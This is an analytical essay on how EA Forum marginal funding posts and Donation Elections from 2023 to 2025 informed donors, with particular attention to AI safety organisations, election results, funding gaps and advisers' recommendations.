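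How much a rejection should worry a donor depends on the reason for it. Suppose half of all projects are good, and a careful funder accepts 80% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones. Only one in five of the projects it rejects is good. But if the funder rejected projects for a reason unrelated to quality, such as a rule against paying for lobbying, half of the rejected projects would still be good, and a donor would learn nothing about a project's quality from its rejection.

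Zhang didn't think donors should always assume the worst. The examples were skewed toward alarming cases, most rejections happen because the expected results don't justify the cost, and in one case Zhang's own worries about an applicant turned out to be unfounded. Austin, a commenter from Manifund, argued that funders should behave like start-up investors, who can accept many failures if they have one enormous success. Jeff Kaufman replied that an investor can only lose the investment, while a bad grant in this field can do harm. Austin answered that if one project in 100 is worth +1,000 and four are worth −100, funding all of them gains 600. If two are worth +1,000 and three are worth −1,000, funding all of them loses 1,000, and careful screening matters much more. Austin's intuition was that the first case is closer to the truth.

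The usual remedy is to ask the other funders. In *Some things I noticed while LARPing as a grantmaker*, Stein-Perlman (2026) recommended this to new grantmakers but warned that they won't always get the full story. Even Manifund checked with other funders on only about two of its first 20 grants, mostly to avoid bothering them. A Forum reader with $500 to give can't realistically ask other funders, but can ask the organization in public.

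A reader did so at the PauseAI US session. Elmore had written that the group received nothing in the main round of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a large funder of AI safety work, after getting smaller grants from it earlier. The reader asked what the fund had said and mentioned adverse selection. Some commenters speculated that funders with investments in AI companies were reluctant to support a campaign against AI development, but another commenter disputed part of this.

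Forethought explained in its post why it still needed donations even though Coefficient Giving and Longview had both evaluated it and were recommending it to donors in their networks. It said that its work was unusual and that the private donors who liked it didn't give on a large enough scale. A reader asked why Coefficient hadn't funded it with money from Good Ventures, the foundation behind much of Coefficient's grantmaking. The head of Forethought replied that it didn't fit Good Ventures' current preferences, but that Coefficient still recommended it. This satisfied the reader, who trusted Coefficient's judgment more than Good Ventures'. The answer is strong because a funder that rejects a project on quality doesn't usually recommend it to others, but it leaves out what donors who had already heard the recommendation thought of it.

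EA Forum's *Marginal Funding Week (Giving Season 2023)* lists a post whose title suggests that individual donors and small donations may be especially helpful to AI safety advocacy in the United States. One reason is that US law limits how much lobbying 501(c)(3) charities can fund. Most grantmakers in effective altruism are 501(c)(3)s, and many impose stricter rules on themselves. Individuals can give to whomever they like. They get no tax deduction for supporting a 501(c)(4), the kind of nonprofit that can lobby freely, but many small donors wouldn't claim one anyway.

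The argument is sound, but it can't fully explain the PauseAI US case, since the Survival and Flourishing Fund had supported the group before. It also applies to every lobbying group, good or bad, so it doesn't help a donor choose between them. *AI policy 501(c)(4) recommendations for individual donors* listed both PauseAI US and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund as "Actively looking for funding", and a commenter complained that it was hard to tell which groups needed money most.

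Some groups want individual donors for independence. PauseAI US advertised its independence from the AI companies and Open Philanthropy, and a comment under the same appeal added that Open Philanthropy wouldn't fund it for political reasons. Donors who share its politics can count that refusal in its favor, but others may see it as the warning Zhang described. The Secure AI Project, another advocacy group, wanted individual donors at any amount to show a broader base of support. For that purpose the number of donors matters more than the total, so a first gift of $50 may help the group more than another $50 from someone who has already given thousands.

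## What donors did with the information

Donors rarely say publicly why they gave, so nobody knows exactly how much the posts influenced them. The evidence consists of a few statements by the Forum's staff, remarks by individual donors and voters, and the results of three Donation Elections.

### Money raised

The Forum's topic page *Marginal Funding Week (2024)* reports that the 2023 posts led to "significant direct donations" and seemed to influence the vote, but gives no figures. A year later Tremlett estimated that organizations had raised between $130,000 and $150,000 by posting during the 2024 giving season. The estimate covers all causes and the whole season. Tremlett didn't explain the calculation or say how much went to AI safety groups.

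That share could be tiny or more than half, depending on whether Tremlett counted the $90,000 gift that a reader announced under PauseAI US's appeal in November 2024. If so, one AI safety group received 60% to 69% of the total from that gift alone, and the roughly 70 others that wrote a post or comment that month shared at most $60,000, or less than $900 each on average. If not, perhaps because the donor had decided to give before reading the appeal, the estimate excludes a gift that could have changed it a great deal.

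MATS has a clearer record of what small donors paid for. It reported on its Manifund page that donations had supported 8.5 extra scholars in the winter of 2023–24 at $22,400 each, or about $190,000 in total. They filled most of the roughly 11 places Kidd mentioned on the Forum in 2024. Donors can rarely compare a quoted price with the actual cost, but here the cost was only about 7% above the $21,000 MATS had quoted in 2023.

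The Forum post probably didn't bring in much of the money. The Manifund donors who explained their gifts cited their own experience of the program. Neel Nanda had mentored scholars there, Tristan Hume had visited and liked the people, and Michaël Rubens Trazzi knew many participants who had found it valuable. None of them mentioned a marginal funding post, and both Nanda and Trazzi described their donations as tokens. Open Philanthropy's *AI Safety Support* (2024) lists two grants to the program, recommended in May 2024 and worth $2.38 million. That is more than 12 times what the Manifund donors had paid for the extra winter places.

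### How voters explained themselves

The best evidence that anyone used the posts comes from comments left by 74 of the 341 voters in the 2023 election. *Winners in the Forum's Donation Election (2023)* (2023) quotes one voter who found the marginal funding posts "super interesting" and gave more points to Rethink Priorities, a research group that works across several causes, because its plans for extra money looked promising. A second had started donating to Rethink Priorities after reading the season's posts. The EA Infrastructure Fund's name had misled a third voter, who thought less of the fund after reading about recent grants.

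In the same election, 32% of voters said the season's activities had changed their donation priorities, though only 16 people reported more than a slight change. Compared with voters who hadn't changed their minds, this group gave more to Rethink Priorities and the Animal Welfare Fund and less to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organization. The sample is small, and people who are open to persuasion may already have had different preferences, but the results show no sign that the season moved readers toward AI safety.

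Some voters thought that AI safety didn't need their money. One believed that the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), which studies how to produce food after a catastrophe, was the only group working on existential risk for which individual donations mattered much, and that the others were mainly short of talent. Another wrote that projects to reduce catastrophic risks were "not capital-constrained right now". The LTFF had been telling Forum readers the opposite since August. Several people who worked on existential risk preferred to donate to other causes, some because they thought those causes needed money more.

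### Election results

No organization devoted mainly to AI safety has won a share of the pot.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voters | 341 | 485 | 314 |
| Money awarded | $34,856 | $25,599 | $15,213 |
| Winners | Rethink Priorities ($12,848), Charity Entrepreneurship's Incubated Charities Fund ($11,351), Animal Welfare Fund ($10,657) | Rethink Priorities ($9,484), Animal Welfare Fund ($8,271), Shrimp Welfare Project ($7,844) | Animal Welfare Fund ($6,694), Shrimp Welfare Project ($4,260), Against Malaria Foundation ($4,260) |
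| AI safety candidates | LTFF fourth and MIRI fifteenth of 24 | PauseAI US in the top six | None among the winners |

The LTFF came very close to winning in 2023. It received 10% of the points in the first count, more than two of the eventual winners received, and its supporters were more likely than any other candidate's to give it their highest score. But only 28% of voters gave it any points, compared with 33% to 41% for the winners, so it gained less as other candidates were eliminated. If CEA had divided the pot in proportion to the first count, the LTFF would have received about $3,500 and MIRI about $1,000.

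Something similar happened to PauseAI US a year later. According to *2024 Donation Election Results* (2024), it was the first choice of 43 voters, compared with 36 for the Shrimp Welfare Project and 32 for Rethink Priorities. Those two won because about 250 people ranked each of them, while only 166 ranked PauseAI US. PauseAI US was also unusually divisive. Of the 44 people who ranked all 38 candidates, ten put it last, twice as many as for any other group. Those 44 aren't typical voters, but the result fits the comments on PauseAI US's work, which one reader described as ranging from pivotal to net negative.

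By 2025 the entire fund would have covered 37% of one MATS fellow at the quoted price of $40,800, or less than a day and a half of Forethought's baseline budget. The largest award would have covered one fellow at Apart Research, with about $1,700 left over. The fund had 44 donors, who gave an average of about $230 if CEA's $5,000 match was used in full. Tremlett (2025), in *Donation Election Fund*, advised anyone who knew of a better opportunity to give to it directly, so donors with strong opinions had good reason not to give through the fund. The smaller fund therefore doesn't show that Forum readers as a whole were giving less.

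### A winner without a funding gap

EA Forum's *Marginal Funding Week (2025)* (2025) describes the event as helping donors find the projects most constrained by funding. The Shrimp Welfare Project was an odd winner by that standard. It had reported no current funding gap because it expected existing donors to cover its core plans. The Animal Welfare Fund reported a gap of $11.6 million, and the Against Malaria Foundation reported one of $462 million.

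This doesn't prove that voters ignored the posts. The project also described ambitious plans that could absorb $5 million to $10 million, and a voter could have read this and decided that a little more money for shrimp would still do more good than filling another organization's funding gap. Another voter might have cast the same ballot out of general enthusiasm, without reading anything. Voters' explanations only help a little in telling these cases apart. One person in the 2025 *Donation Election Discussion Thread* chose three global health groups, reasoning that individual donations often do most for growing organizations that do one thing well, but also said they knew and admired some of the people who ran them.

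Many voters may not have known that there was no funding gap. The candidate table by Tremlett and Valerie gave the price of a stunning machine and the $5 million to $10 million expansion, but omitted that the core plans were covered. The MATS entry listed the cost per fellow, the alumni figures and the plans for growth, but left out the support from Coefficient Giving that Kidd had mentioned in the thread by Howard and Tremlett. These omissions weren't policy, because the entry for Rethink Priorities mentioned money from Coefficient.

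The previous year's summary of PauseAI US had made the opposite mistake. *Meet the candidates in the Forum's Donation Election 2024* listed the group's annual salaries, event costs and overheads but left out that the group had money only until the end of the year, which made an urgent appeal look like an ordinary budget. In all three cases, the missing fact was the one donors most needed to judge the effect of a gift.

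### Why so few AI safety groups take part

Of the 48 candidates in the 2025 table, 18 worked on animal welfare, 17 on global health and three on AI safety (Apart Research, Forethought and MATS). Another four planned to spend part of their money on AI: Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund, Sentinel, Rethink Priorities, and CEEALAR, which houses people from the effective altruism community while they study or do research.

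The election's rules explain some of this. MIRI published its fundraiser on 2 December and the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, followed two days later, according to EA Forum's *Giving Season (2025)* (2025). Both missed the week in which candidates had to post. Talos, which trains people for AI policy jobs in Europe, and Amplify, which does marketing for effective altruism and AI safety, posted in time but don't appear in the table. Amplify said in its post's title that it had money only until January, so it can't have been left out for lack of need. The two groups may have lacked the right charitable status or chosen not to stand. Even if all four had entered, AI safety would have had only seven candidates out of 52.

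The first election had the same problem. MATS and PIBBSS had both described what they would do with extra money, but in *Meet the candidates in the Forum's Donation Election (2023)*, Lizka (2023) had to list them separately from the official candidates.

The small pot is a weaker explanation, because the Against Malaria Foundation entered even though a few thousand dollars would matter even less to it than to Forethought, which wanted $3.9 million. A large charity may have fundraising staff who can write a post in an afternoon, while a small research team has to take the time from its research.

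AI safety's dependence on a few large funders probably matters more. In *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety*, Benjamin Todd estimated that more than half of all philanthropic money for AI safety came from Good Ventures, and that the groups it supported often got about 80% of their funding from it. Such a group gains far more from a good application to one grantmaker than from a popular Forum post.

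Readers' priorities also reduce the reward for posting. In 2023, voters gave 22% of their points to the six candidates concerned with catastrophic risks and the far future, compared with 30% for animal welfare. One voter in the 2024 *Donation Election Discussion Thread* regretted that people seemed to pick organizations they had heard of and ones that matched their "team". Readers did show some interest in AI safety, as PauseAI US's question session drew 57 comments, more than any other item on the Forum's list for that year's week. The results also depend partly on which organizations enter the election, so a ballot with three AI safety groups doesn't measure how much support a wider selection would have received.

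### How advisers find gaps

As a recommender for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Todd had helped decide its grants. Todd found funding gaps by starting from what the largest donor, Good Ventures, wouldn't fund. Good Ventures had recently stopped funding several kinds of work, including many Republican-leaning think tanks, research on digital sentience, and the online forum LessWrong and related groups. It also avoided or only partly funded many think tanks outside the United States, some of which didn't want to seem influenced by an American organization.

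Todd guessed that groups in these categories could reach only about a quarter of the available philanthropic money. They also faced a funding bar 1.5 to 3 times as high in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's round. If funders judged projects the same way, a dollar given to one of these groups would do 1.5 to 3 times as much good as the last dollar Good Ventures spent. This is one person's rough estimate, but it gives donors a reason for the funding gap that is unrelated to the organization's quality, which most marginal funding posts don't. Todd still told readers to ask around for criticism of any group they were considering.

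The Survival and Flourishing Fund went further than Todd's categories by publishing a list of the groups that would have received more if it had allocated another $5 million or $10 million. It had given away more than $19 million in that round, against an initial target of $5 million to $15 million. The list resembles the LTFF's budget tiers but names real organizations. It has a similar weakness, because the recommenders had thought less carefully about money they weren't going to spend. Todd's own suggestions included specific amounts. SecureBio, which works on biological risks, had received $250,000, and Todd would have been happy to see it get $1 million. Todd thought funding more fellows at MATS was reasonable, but that each additional fellow was probably worth less than the one before, a judgment missing from MATS's own appeals.

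Zvi Mowshowitz (2025), in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, sorted organizations by how much more money they could use and how confident he was in them. A group with low needs could probably fill its gap with less than $250,000, while one with high needs could make good use of more than $2 million. He also recommended some groups that he said didn't need money. For example, he listed the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, with high confidence and "None Right Now" under funding needed. The Forum's table had no similar column to show voters how much funding the Shrimp Welfare Project needed.

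His list is less useful for judging groups that aren't on it, because a donor can't tell why a group was left out. Mowshowitz silently omitted organizations he considered poor uses of marginal money, but he also omitted some that had asked him to, some he didn't know well enough, and some he ran out of time to cover. He disclosed a conflict of interest over his first choice, Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong. He sits on the board of its former parent organization.

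Mowshowitz also objected to thinking only about the margin. If donors always ask what one more dollar would do, an organization that leaves its best work unfunded looks more deserving than one that has secured it. Donors who give only as a last resort therefore reward groups for putting their core programs at risk. He suggested giving some money in recognition of past work and not worrying too much about modest overfunding. On this view, the voters who chose the Shrimp Welfare Project were right not to punish it for planning ahead. The objection applies most to large funders, whose habits organizations can learn and exploit. Someone giving $200 once barely affects incentives and can reasonably care more about what the money will do.

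Large donors can also get private advice. Todd told people giving at least $250,000 a year to contact Open Philanthropy, which regularly recommended grants to donors other than Good Ventures. Smaller donors had to rely on public lists. Staff at Coefficient Giving published suggestions for individual donors on 22 December 2025, two weeks after the election closed.

### Forecasts at different funding levels

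In mid-2026 the forecasting company FutureSearch estimated the chance that various AI safety projects would reach a stated goal, both with no new grant and with grants of different sizes. This is close to what a donor wants to know. In an invented example, if a project had a 20% chance of success without a grant and a 23% chance with $300,000, the grant would raise the chance by three percentage points, at a cost of $100,000 per point.

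The goals were very strict, however. For Forethought to succeed, two official documents from governments or leading AI companies had to cite its new work as a basis for action by December 2028. PauseAI US had to get at least ten sitting members of Congress to sign a single document publicly credited to it. FutureSearch repeatedly noted that officials and companies rarely give outside groups formal credit, which lowers the chances of success at any funding level. A small difference in the forecasts between funding levels may therefore mean that the goal is hard to reach by any route, and it doesn't prove that the money would achieve little. The forecasts don't measure what a grant achieves, since most of the outcomes won't be known until the end of 2028.

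The descriptions of what would happen without a grant may be more useful than the probabilities. An old appeal from Apart Research warned that its funding was about to expire, but FutureSearch found that the appeal was out of date and that Apart was still running with about four full-time staff. Timaeus, a research group with an open request on Manifund, had merged into a much larger nonprofit. The Center on Long-Term Risk, by contrast, was still well short of its $400,000 target in late July. FutureSearch also warned that a very large grant to the researcher Abram Demski, who already had funding for 2026, might lead other funders to give less later.
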